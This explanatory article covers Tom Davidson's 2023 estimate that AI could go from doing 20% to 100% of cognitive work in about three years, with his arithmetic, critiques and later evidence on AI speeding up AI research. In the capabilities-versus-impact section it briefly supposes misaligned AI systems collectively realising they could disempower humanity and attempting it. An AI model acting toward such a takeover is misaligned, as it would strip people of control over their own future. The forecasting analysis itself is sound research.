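# Tom Davidson's 2023 public explanations of AI takeoff

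## What was Davidson trying to explain in 2023, and to whom?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence approaches human-level ability and then passes it. Its length matters because people would have to do much of their testing, regulating and adjusting during that time. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's paid thinking work to being able to do all of it. His median estimate was about three years. He spent a good part of the year explaining this estimate, often to people who would never open the economic model behind it.

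Davidson came from outside machine learning. He studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, taught science at a comprehensive school in East London and worked as a data scientist at an education start-up. In a three-hour interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a popular podcast, he said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* first made the dangers of AI seem plausible to him. Critiques by Ben Garfinkel and Tom Adamczewski in 2020 left him "a little bit disillusioned", but he later returned to an adjusted version of the argument. He has since moved to Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the impact of AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

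### The order of events

Davidson did most of his public explaining before the report was finished. He released a draft in January 2023 together with a post on LessWrong, a forum where people had argued about AI takeoff for years. A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson (2023), *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is dated 23 January. ChatGPT had then been out for less than two months, and GPT-4 had not yet been released.

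The LessWrong version, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is for readers who already know the debate. Davidson used terms such as "Chinchilla scaling" (a rule for how much data to give a model of a given size) without explaining them. He wanted to pass on conclusions that he thought would hold even for someone who rejected his framework, and said he was not summarising the report. The research organisation Epoch AI coded the model and then built a website where readers could try their own assumptions, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

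In March he presented the draft at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The host was Garfinkel, by then GovAI's acting director, whose critique had shaken Davidson three years earlier. GovAI published the recording as *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

The 80,000 Hours interview followed on 5 May and is the place to start for anyone new to the subject. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Davidson what "compute" means, what a training run is, and whether he intuitively believed his own result. GPT-4 had come out since January, and several of his answers revised what he had written then. Five days after the interview, his short post "Continuous doesn't mean slow", whose title summarizes its argument, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had written it for *Planned Obsolescence*, a blog about AI's future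 that Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper mostly wrote.

The final report, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), came out on 27 June in four parts. It was written for modellers, and Davidson advised even them against reading it from top to bottom. On 8 September he returned to a general audience with a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), which covers topics ranging from historical analogies to whether financial markets are pricing in a fast takeoff. The same month he spoke to a technical audience at the AI company Anthropic. In that talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, he used "AGI" to mean AI that could fully automate AI research and development, a lower bar than he used everywhere else.

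### The measuring rod

Bostrom had measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Davidson measured it from an earlier point because he thought the more important disagreement was about the years before human-level AI, when AI is still worse than people overall but already matters a great deal.

Davidson measures takeoff as the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. 20%-AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned for it in 2020, and 100%-AI could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is anything a person could do remotely, without handling objects. In a house move, planning the order in which to carry the boxes counts, but carrying them does not. Driving also counts, because giving a computer control of the wheel and pedals is the easy part of automating it.

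Davidson also used driving as his worked example. Suppose drivers around the world earn $2 trillion a year. World GDP is about $100 trillion, so Davidson told 80,000 Hours that automating all driving would amount to automating 2% of tasks. This uses the wrong denominator, because only about half of GDP goes to workers. Davidson had noted this in the LessWrong post, where he valued 20% automation at $10 trillion a year rather than $20 trillion. Dividing the drivers' $2 trillion by $50 trillion makes driving 4% of tasks. The LessWrong version must be right, since under the podcast's rule an AI that took over every paid task would score only 50%, and 100%-AI could never exist. Strictly, the denominator should be pay for cognitive work alone, which would put driving somewhat above 4%. The error doesn't affect the three-year estimate, but a listener who used the podcast's rule to calculate the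 economic value of 20%-AI would be off by a factor of two.

Davidson called the choice of 20% as the starting point "fairly arbitrary" in the final report. He thought 5% was too low because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could get AI there, and on the corrected arithmetic driving alone nearly would. A starting point of 50% would be too late, because AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

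The 2020 weights deal with a subtler problem. When a machine takes over a task, the task gets cheap, and its share of the economy shrinks. Around 1500 nearly everyone worked in agriculture; Davidson put its share of GDP today at under 5%. Someone who judged farm machinery by that share would conclude that it had hardly changed anything. With AI, he told Rodriguez, the same mistake could leave people thinking that it is "never doing anything, when it's actually done almost everything". Fixing the weights at a past date prevents this. The exact year matters little, and the LessWrong post has 2022 in one place and 2020 in another. Davidson acknowledged in the report that a list of tasks from 2020 leaves out the new ones that keep appearing in the economy.

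AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganising work, even if nobody has done it yet. The share of tasks AI can readily automate is therefore a measure of what AI could do, which makes it hard to estimate. In January Davidson reasoned from AI's economic impact, which he put at under $100 billion a year, that it could not readily automate even 1% of tasks. By the time of the interview he had been playing with GPT-4 and thought that 10% might be possible "today, or within a year". Some of that jump was due to GPT-4 itself, and some was surely due to his switch from looking at revenue to looking at what the model seemed able to do if someone put in the work.

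100%-AI also differs slightly from AGI. Davidson usually uses "AGI" to mean AI that can readily perform any cognitive task as well as a human professional. 100%-AI requires both that ability and enough computer chips to run all the copies needed to replace everyone doing those tasks.

All of this describes what Davidson called capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows, and the two can happen years apart. He considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, such as the time for GDP growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year, but AI's abilities might improve explosively while bottlenecks held GDP back. In the LessWrong post he guessed that, if people manage to align AI (make it reliably pursue what they want), its deployment would take around ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of economic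 tasks, compared with roughly three years for the abilities themselves. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms resist being replaced, and many people would hesitate to let AI run a government even with good evidence that it was safe. He held this view only weakly. For misaligned AI he expected impact to take off faster than capabilities, because its impact could jump when AI systems collectively realised they could disempower humanity and tried to.

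### Smooth or fast

Before 2023, the usual labels in this debate were "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff". "Slow" could mean either that AI's abilities rise smoothly, with no sudden jump, or that the rise takes a long time. Davidson thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer because a smooth rise can still be very steep, as Scott Alexander reported in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. An earlier post, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, had already tried to spell out the practical differences between a discontinuous takeoff and one that is fast but continuous. Davidson added a quantitative forecast of a fast but continuous takeoff, which niplav (2024) rated "quite fast" but not very discontinuous in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*.

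The best-known case for a smooth takeoff is a 2018 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies tend to start out worse than what they will replace, then improve and eventually overtake it. Before there is an extremely capable AI, there should therefore be a slightly less capable one, which people will already be using because it is worth a lot of money. Very powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Christiano called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is still much faster than ordinary growth, since output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

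Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed with much of this. Christiano had written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this framing disingenuous, because people who hold slow-takeoff views usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from today. His deeper objection was that a process can be continuous at some level and still produce results that look like a jump to people living through them. For example, the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not have to follow an attack a tenth the size a year earlier. Davidson thought Yudkowsky's view was also partly based on comparing chimpanzees with humans, whose brains are only about three times larger but who can do enormously more.

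Davidson called the evolutionary argument the most convincing reason he had known, before writing the report, to expect a very fast takeoff, but he explained to Rodriguez why he gives it little weight. Evolution did not select for scientific ability in our ancestors, because science was of little use to them for most of prehistory. Once science became useful, evolution could redirect existing mental resources to it. He compared this to COVID vaccines, whose number shot up around 2020 because society changed its priorities, without a matching leap in its skill at making vaccines. AI developers, by contrast, try to get useful work out of their systems at every stage, so those systems should not have a large store of unused ability.

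The reply depends on its premise, which Davidson weakened a moment later by noting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to predict the next word of internet text, a very different task from advancing science. If developers were leaving scientific ability untapped, training AI for science instead could produce a jump close to the one the evolutionary argument predicts. He accepted this as a reason to expect a faster takeoff.

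So Davidson sided with Christiano on smoothness but did not accept that takeoff would be slow. In the LessWrong post he tentatively put the probability of a substantial discontinuity around the human range at "~6%". He used the definition from the research group AI Impacts, which is a single jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The figure is his personal judgement, not an output of his model, which assumes that progress is continuous. He said the question was not the main focus of his research, so the figure deserves less weight than the numbers he worked hardest on.

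### What the framework took from Bio Anchors

The model measures progress in compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so Davidson used effective compute, the amount of compute that 2020 algorithms would have needed to do as well. If a developer uses twice as much compute as last year, with algorithms that are twice as good, effective compute has quadrupled. The framework makes the strong assumption that some amount of compute, however huge, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years for experts to adapt their methods to it. Someone who thinks AGI needs a wholly new approach will reject the framework because of this assumption.

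Davidson inherited the assumption from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which his colleague Ajeya Cotra forecast when AGI would arrive. She gave a probability distribution for the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, then assumed that this requirement would fall steadily as algorithms improved and that the largest training runs would grow steadily. AGI becomes possible when the largest runs meet the requirement. Davidson kept this structure and used her distribution in his main forecast, but he made two large changes. First, algorithms and chips improve at a constant exponential rate in Bio Anchors, while in his model their progress depends on research spending, which grows faster as AI starts to show its economic value. He modeled this progress with standard economic equations in which each further improvement may take more effort than the last. Second, he let AI take over part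 of the work before it reaches human level, including research on algorithms and chips, so that each advance helps bring about the next. Davidson reported a median date for AGI of 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors. His model also allowed more money for the largest training runs and let developers make up for a smaller training run by giving a system longer to think.

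## How could AI go from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in about three years?

Davidson got to three years by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train 100%-AI than 20%-AI, which he called the difficulty gap. The speed is how fast the effective compute in the largest training runs grows. Because it grows by multiplying, the division uses logarithms:

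*years of takeoff = log(difficulty gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)*

If the gap is 1,000x and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts three years, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

### The difficulty gap

Neither 20%-AI nor 100%-AI existed in 2023, so Davidson had to guess the gap between them from indirect evidence. He gave 80,000 Hours a median of 3,000x and thought anything from 10x to 1,000,000x was plausible. His best guess in the LessWrong post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* was 10,000x. At tenfold growth a year, the difference between 3,000x and 10,000x comes to half a year, which matters much less than the width of the plausible range, from one year to six.

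The argument for a small gap compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. If a chimpanzee couldn't do 20% of cognitive tasks even after evolution had shaped it for them, then tripling the size of a brain is enough to get from under 20% to 100%. An AI model that is three times bigger also needs about three times as much training data, so its training compute goes up roughly tenfold, which makes the gap 10x. The gap could be smaller, because humans have only one to two times as long to learn as chimpanzees do, while the bigger model gets triple the data.

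All of this depends on Davidson's supposition about the chimpanzee, which he introduced with a "perhaps". Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for office work, just as it didn't select our ancestors for science, and nobody knows how well a chimpanzee bred for office work would do.

Differences between people support the same conclusion. Someone with a 10% bigger brain scores about 5 IQ points higher on average. If every further 10% added another 5 points, a brain three times bigger would be worth about 60 points and one ten times bigger about 120. But human brains vary in size by only about 10% in either direction, so this extends a modest correlation far beyond the data. In the final report, Davidson described it as "extrapolating heroically".

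A more practical argument is that jobs are hard to split up. Davidson could not hand GPT-4 a fifth of his own work because its parts were too interconnected. Firms usually solve this by reorganising, but that is slow. Moving from paper files to computer records took decades. If AGI is only ten years away, firms will not have time to do this. The first AI to take over a fifth of someone's job would then have to understand nearly the whole job, and would not be far from doing the rest.

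Davidson acknowledged that the arguments from brains treat intelligence as a single scale. His main reason for expecting a larger gap is that AI is much better at some tasks than at others. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which contains millions of emails and news articles but little about how to lay out a factory floor. Some of what factory workers know has never been written down. Other tasks need extreme reliability. A driver who is 99% reliable is useless, even though the same rate would make an email-drafting program very useful. AI could therefore learn the easiest fifth of tasks long before the hardest.

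Most people worked in agriculture in 1700, and Davidson thinks we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time, with machines that are nowhere near able to do all of them. Extrapolating from existing GPT models, he also expected future ones to solve some language tests with about 10,000 times less training compute than others, and paid work is far more varied than a set of language tests. The language test evidence deserves more weight than the chimpanzee comparison because it comes from AI.

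### How fast effective compute grows

Davidson named three sources of growth in the interview. Spending on the largest training runs had about tripled each year over the previous decade. The compute a dollar buys was doubling every two and a half years, or 1.32x a year. Algorithms were doubling in efficiency about every 15 months, or 1.74x a year. He said these trends combine to a factor of 10 every year, but 3 × 1.32 × 1.74 is only about 7.

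The missing figure is probably an estimate that Davidson cited in the LessWrong post but not in the interview. Epoch AI had found that image recognition algorithms were doubling in efficiency every 10 months, or 2.3x a year, which brings the product to about 9. Later in the interview, Davidson said chips and algorithms together contributed 3x a year, which fits the 10-month doubling but not the 15-month one. He explained in a later note that the 10x figure described AI as a whole over ten years, and that large language models had grown more slowly, at about 6x a year. Most of his argument is about language models, so 6x is the better starting point.

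The choice makes a difference of about a year at his median gap:

| Difficulty gap | Years at 6x a year | Years at 10x a year | Years at 30x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3,000x | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 10,000x | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000x | 7.7 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Effective compute has to grow about 14-fold a year to cross a 3,000x gap in exactly three years. Past growth was slower than that on both of Davidson's figures.

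The trends might not last, either. Spending on a single training run can triple every year only while there are more chips to buy or divert from other uses. Davidson thinks either outcome is possible, depending on how much the training run that produces 20%-AI costs. If it costs $1 billion, a company could spend 10 or 100 times as much soon afterwards, but if it already costs $100 billion, there is little room to increase spending.

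Davidson projects slower growth in the final report than he did on the podcast. In a simple version of his model without any help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then only 2.5-fold once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. At those rates, crossing a 10,000x gap takes eight years. Adding more realistic bottlenecks makes it twelve, and letting AI do some of the research cuts it to five. He then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn assumptions and got a median of three years. The median is that low partly because he excluded combinations that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's work, which shrank the typical gap to about 2,000x. The podcast and the report both arrive at three years, but a listener could think that this speed comes mostly from past trends, whereas in the report it comes mostly from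 AI's own contribution.

Epoch AI has since tested whether AI's abilities are improving faster than before. It fitted straight and upward-bending curves to the history of four measures of ability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This fits Davidson's expectation that progress would speed up, but it can't confirm his figures for spending, chips or algorithms. His three factors also leave out progress from extra thinking time, although the full model includes it.

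### What happens when AI does part of the research

If AI takes over half the tasks involved in improving algorithms, researchers can put all their time into the other half and get through twice as much of it. Research then goes twice as fast, as long as AI keeps up on its own half. In general, automating a share *x* of the tasks speeds up research by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*), which is 1.25 at 20% automation, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%.

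In the final report, Davidson treats this simple rule as giving the minimum speedup, because there may be enough copies of an AI to do much more work on the automated tasks than is needed to keep up with the humans doing the rest. How much the extra work helps depends on how well it can make up for a shortage of work on other tasks. His best guess is that the maximum speedup is the cube of the minimum, so automating half the tasks would speed up research by between 2x and 8x.

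Davidson told 80,000 Hours that chips and algorithms would improve two to three times faster than before, on average, between 20%-AI and 100%-AI. Doubling the speed fits two years of progress into one, so a 3x yearly gain in effective compute becomes 9x, which he rounded to 10x. Increased spending multiplies this by another 3x, giving the 30x in the table's last column.

The rule could fail in several ways. It assumes that researchers move straight to the remaining tasks, which Davidson thought realistic for AI labs and chip designers because nobody would lay off people so much in demand. It also assumes that the remaining tasks go faster when people spend more time on them, but more effort doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment to finish, and a lab has only so much compute for experiments. Doubling the number of people on a problem usually less than doubles progress, since they duplicate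 one another's work. Checking the AI's work also adds a task that wasn't on the original list.

Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report Davidson had built on, quantified some of these limits in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimated how much faster researchers must work for AI as a whole to improve twice as fast. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside bigger training runs, so algorithms have to improve about two to three times faster. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. By Davidson's formulas, a lab would have to automate between 54% and 90% of its researchers' tasks to reach that. The rule may still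 describe how much faster the researchers work, but overall progress speeds up far less.

### Did AI research go first?

Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most of the economy. AI has plenty of code to learn from, the work happens on a computer, and AI researchers know their own workflow better than anyone else's. They don't need to find customers or wait for a regulator. They are also expensive, so doubling the output of an engineer who earns $500,000 a year is worth much more than doubling that of most other workers. He guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it might do 40% or 50% of those in AI R&D. In the final report, the possibility of such a head start shortens the median estimate from four years to three.

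In an early randomised trial by METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had sped them up. The slowdown may be specific to the tools of early 2025 and the setting of the trial. The more lasting lesson is that people are poor judges of how much AI is helping them.

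*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published by OpenAI on 6 September 2026, reported that the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. However, an agent can run all day without achieving much. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

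OpenAI's sequel of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has better evidence because it measures success. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026) but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

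The 46% figure is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not a share of all the work they do, so it can't be put into Davidson's rule to get a speed-up of 1.9x. Both jobs belong to AI research, the field that Davidson thought suited AI best, yet AI is about three times as likely to succeed at one as at the other. That favours his argument for a large difficulty gap over the argument from chimpanzees.

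The most direct evidence on speed comes from Anthropic, a rival lab, where METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was accelerating research. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3x to 3x. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The speedup estimate drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other labs' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration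 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If the estimate is about right, it matches Davidson's forecast surprisingly closely. By Cotra's reasoning, a doubling of overall progress implies that algorithms are improving two to three times faster, which is the average acceleration Davidson expected between 20%-AI and 100%-AI. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12x, close to Cotra's 10x, though the 2025 trial is a reason to treat such reports with great caution. The two labs' accounts differ on what comes next. Lorica reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the coming year. OpenAI expected compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate to increasingly limit progress.

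This supports only half of Davidson's premise. AI is clearly doing a good deal of AI research. But none of these studies uses the same method to measure the share of tasks AI could readily automate in the rest of the economy, so they can't show that research was automated first.

### Why an earlier AGI means a faster takeoff

Davidson's probabilities depend heavily on how much compute AGI would have needed with 2020 algorithms. His median was 10³⁶ FLOP, a million million times as much as the largest training runs with published figures had used. In the LessWrong post he also gave the probabilities he would hold if his median were 10³¹:

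| Takeoff lasts less than | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

All of these figures assume that AGI arrives by 2100. He reached them by judgement, adjusting the model's output for things it leaves out, such as sudden jumps and delays in putting AI to use, and he warned that they were "not robust". When he counted from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI R&D instead, the figures for the higher requirement fell to 10%, 30% and 70%, because that period starts before AI can do much to speed up its own development.

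If AGI is easier to build, takeoff is shorter, partly because there is a lower limit on the effective compute gap between 20%-AI and AGI. If AGI takes only 1,000 times more effective compute than today's best systems, and those systems are not yet 20%-AI, the gap must be less than 1,000x. There is also more room to raise spending, because training runs will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins. Davidson thought in 2023 that this share could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 it could grow by a factor of only 10 to 100. In the interview he added that if AGI came early, chips and algorithms would not yet have reached their limits.

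The relationship reverses if the difficulty of AGI stays fixed. A wider gap then makes 20%-AI easier to build, so it comes sooner and has longer to help with the remaining research. When Davidson tried this in his model, making takeoff two years shorter delayed 100%-AI by three years.

By May 2023 he thought 10³⁶ was too high, because GPT-4 had impressed him and AI in general was improving much faster than he would have predicted. He told 80,000 Hours that he would now use a lower figure, which would make takeoff even faster, but he didn't say what figure. The final report kept 10³⁶ a month later. That number now looks too high. In the report's best-guess scenario, 20%-AI takes 10³² FLOP of effective compute, and the best systems of the time were at around 3 × 10²⁴. Even tenfold growth every year since then would have brought them only to about 10²⁸ by late 2026, still 10,000 times too low.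 AI that far below the threshold should not be doubling the pace of a leading lab, even allowing for research being easier to automate than other work.

Davidson also concluded that anyone who expected AGI in the 2020s or early 2030s, as he believed many people at the labs did, should expect takeoff to last less than three years, most likely one or two.

### What would make it last more than ten years

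A large difficulty gap isn't enough to make takeoff last over a decade. At 6x growth a year, even a gap of 1,000,000x takes less than eight years to cross. To take more than a decade, growth would have to average less than 4x a year with a gap that size, or less than about 2.2x with a gap of 3,000x, and stay that low while AI is helping with the research. In the LessWrong post, Davidson wrote that he struggled to get his model to produce a takeoff that long unless AGI required at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

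Davidson described to Rodriguez how progress might slow. In this scenario, AGI turns out to be so hard that developers almost have to rerun evolution. Chips reach their physical limits first, and AI assistants can't find a way around them. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the largest training runs and can't spend much more. Further progress has to come from better algorithms, but these improve more slowly too, because much of their earlier improvement came from having more compute for experiments every year.

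Someone could also expect a long takeoff if they rejected the framework and thought current methods would get stuck however much compute they used. Davidson thought this view was "looking worse and worse with each passing year". The best defense he could offer was that the human brain does an enormous number of different things, and at least one that matters may need a complete rewrite of how AI works. He avoided naming any particular thing that AI would never do, since such predictions tend to fail once developers train a bigger model.

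## Why can smooth progress still be fast, and what would follow human-level AI?

Davidson's three-year estimate covers only the period up to 100%-AI. He expected progress after that to be even faster, and his shortest explanation of why is the post "Continuous doesn't mean slow." Planned Obsolescence (2023) released an audio version of the post on 12 April, three weeks before his podcast interview. Cotra and Piper, in *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, summarize the post in two claims. Once a lab has AI that can fully replace its employees, it can multiply its workforce 100,000x. If those AIs then do AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

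In this argument, a lab trains an AI that can do its employees' jobs, and the chips used for training can run an enormous number of copies of it. The lab sets the copies to work on AI research, and AI improves so quickly that it far surpasses human ability within months. This can happen without a sudden jump, because a model trained with slightly more effective compute is still only slightly better than the one before, but each new model arrives much sooner after the last.

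### How one model becomes a workforce

Developers train a language model by giving it the start of a web page and having it predict the next word, trillions of times. Doing this one word at a time would take years, so labs use a huge number of chips that work on millions of examples at once. The lab still has those chips when training ends. A trained model also writes by predicting one word after another, so hardware that processed that much text in a few months can run a great many copies of the model.

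Some invented but plausible numbers show the scale. Suppose a lab trains a model on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text, each about three-quarters of a word) in 100 days. Its chips get through about 1.2 million tokens a second. Learning from a token takes roughly three times as much computing as producing one, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the model. The same chips could therefore write about 3.5 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, there is room for about 350,000 copies:

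*copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)*

The size of the model cancels out, since a bigger model takes more computing power to run but also needed more chips to train. This matters because the figures in Davidson's podcast example are inconsistent. He supposed 300 million calculations per word and 10 trillion words, which makes 3 × 10²¹ calculations, about 300 times fewer than the 10²⁴ he had given earlier for large language models.

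Davidson guessed, without working it out, that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about a million copies of it, though he said the true number might be a bit lower. The illustration gives a roughly similar figure of 350,000. At ten tokens a second, each copy produces about 450 words a minute, much faster than anyone talks. Copies also don't sleep, so 350,000 of them work as many hours a week as 1.5 million people with full-time jobs.

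Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the number of copies would be more like 100 million for an AI able to replace everyone at a lab. That is 100,000 times the staff of a lab with 1,000 employees, which matches the figure in the post. The number rises because developers train bigger models on more data. If training takes as long as before, the number of copies grows in proportion to the data. Developers who use 100 times more data also make the model 100 times bigger, so getting from a million copies to 100 million takes about 10,000 times more training compute than GPT-4 used. This fits Davidson's view at the time that AGI was very hard to build. If AGI turns out to be easier to build, it will arrive with fewer copies, which partly offsets his other reasons for thinking that an early AGI means a fast takeoff.

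The count also depends on how long each copy has to think. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson noted that if AGI was still out of reach by about 2035, there would be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of the best existing AIs. Developers could use some of that capacity to improve a weaker model's performance, for example by having it reason step by step or make many attempts and keep the best. He thought this could bring AGI forward by about five years. But computing used to improve each copy's performance can't also be used to run more copies. If the first AI that matches a human researcher needs 1,000 times as much computing per task as the simple count assumes, 100 million copies do the work of 100,000. That is still 100 times the staff of a 1,000-person lab, but far less than the 100,000 times that the simple count implies.

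### Less than a year to superintelligence

Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year unless people chose to go slower, which he thought they definitely should. The scenario he described to Rodriguez begins when AI makes the people who work on AI about five times as productive, which he expected within 10 to 15 years and possibly sooner. Soon afterwards, AI can do everything staff at OpenAI and DeepMind do on their computers. He considered a 1,000x improvement in a year a "natural, kind of conservative default" once AI reaches that point.

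Some of that would come from making the software more efficient. Davidson described 3x gains as ordinary, and they can come from changes such as a better algorithm or code that makes better use of the chips. Three such gains multiply to 27x, enough to turn 100 million copies into 2.7 billion on the same hardware. Governments and companies would also invest heavily, because they would want smarter AI for medicine, climate technology and national power.

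Davidson didn't say what the 1,000x measures. If it is effective compute, it amounts to three or four years of progress at past rates, which is less extreme than it sounds. He would then be assuming that a workforce 100,000 times larger makes progress three or four times as fast, which leaves a lot of room for wasted effort, duplicated work and waiting. It is harder to judge whether three or four years of progress would be enough to reach superintelligence. If the step from chimpanzees to humans corresponds to 10x, then 1,000x is three steps of that size, but this relies on the same shaky comparison as the case for a small difficulty gap.

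### Would the researchers run out of chips?

The main objection is that research requires experiments as well as thinking. A billion brilliant researchers sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Davidson replied on the podcast that researchers who are short of experiments will get much more out of each one. A laboratory today might be in use for only half the time it could be. AIs could spend months planning a single experiment, give the people running it precise instructions, and analyse the results "from 100 different angles". They could also pay people well to keep laboratories open all night, and later use robots. Human trials would be hardest to speed up, but he suggested that AIs could learn a lot from existing data and long interviews, and eventually from simulated copies of volunteers' brains. That last idea assumes a technology at least as difficult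 as the problem it is meant to solve.

This works better for chemistry than for AI research, where experiments run on chips that labs already try to keep busy day and night. There is little idle time to recover, so the gain has to come from choosing and designing experiments better. The copies also run on the same chips as the experiments, so a lab that used every chip to run its 100 million AI researchers would have none left for testing their ideas.

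Davidson took up this problem in more detail after moving to Forethought. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies, a small sample but one that runs AI experiments professionally. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, had replaced every employee, providing 900 times as much research labour with no matching increase in chips. The researchers expected computing power for experiments to become a major bottleneck, so that progress would speed up by far less than 900 times.

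Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether better software could keep speeding up its own development even if the number of chips stayed fixed. More efficient software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles.

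If *r* is exactly 1, doubling efficiency again takes twice as much research, but the workforce has also doubled, so progress keeps a steady pace. If *r* is 2 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about eight and a half and the one after that takes six, with each doubling faster than the last until the software nears its limits. If *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and then 48 months, and progress keeps slowing down. Eth and Davidson thought *r* was more likely to be above 1 than below it, but the evidence comes from years when researchers were also getting more chips, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress was due to their ideas.

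Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of the effect in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At 10x a year, three years of progress is 1,000x, the gain Davidson had called conservative in 2023. He and Houlden thought a gain that large only somewhat more likely than not, but their estimate left out growth in the number of chips, which would add to the gain.

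Researchers still disagree about how far thinking can replace experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation of research speed-ups, 100,000 times more labour makes research about 316 times faster at first. If experiments are indispensable, research may become only a few times faster, no matter how many researchers there are. Davidson leans towards the first view, partly because researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and more of those fit on the same chips as algorithms improve. Existing data can't settle the question, because nobody has had a research workforce thousands of times larger on the same hardware.

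### Explosive growth

If AI can do all research, it can also speed up progress in other technologies. Davidson used "explosive growth" to mean the world economy growing about ten times faster than it did over the last century, or 30% a year instead of 3%. At that rate, output doubles in under three years. He asked Rodriguez to imagine all the changes between the clumsy computers of 1970 and today's laptops and smartphones happening in five years.

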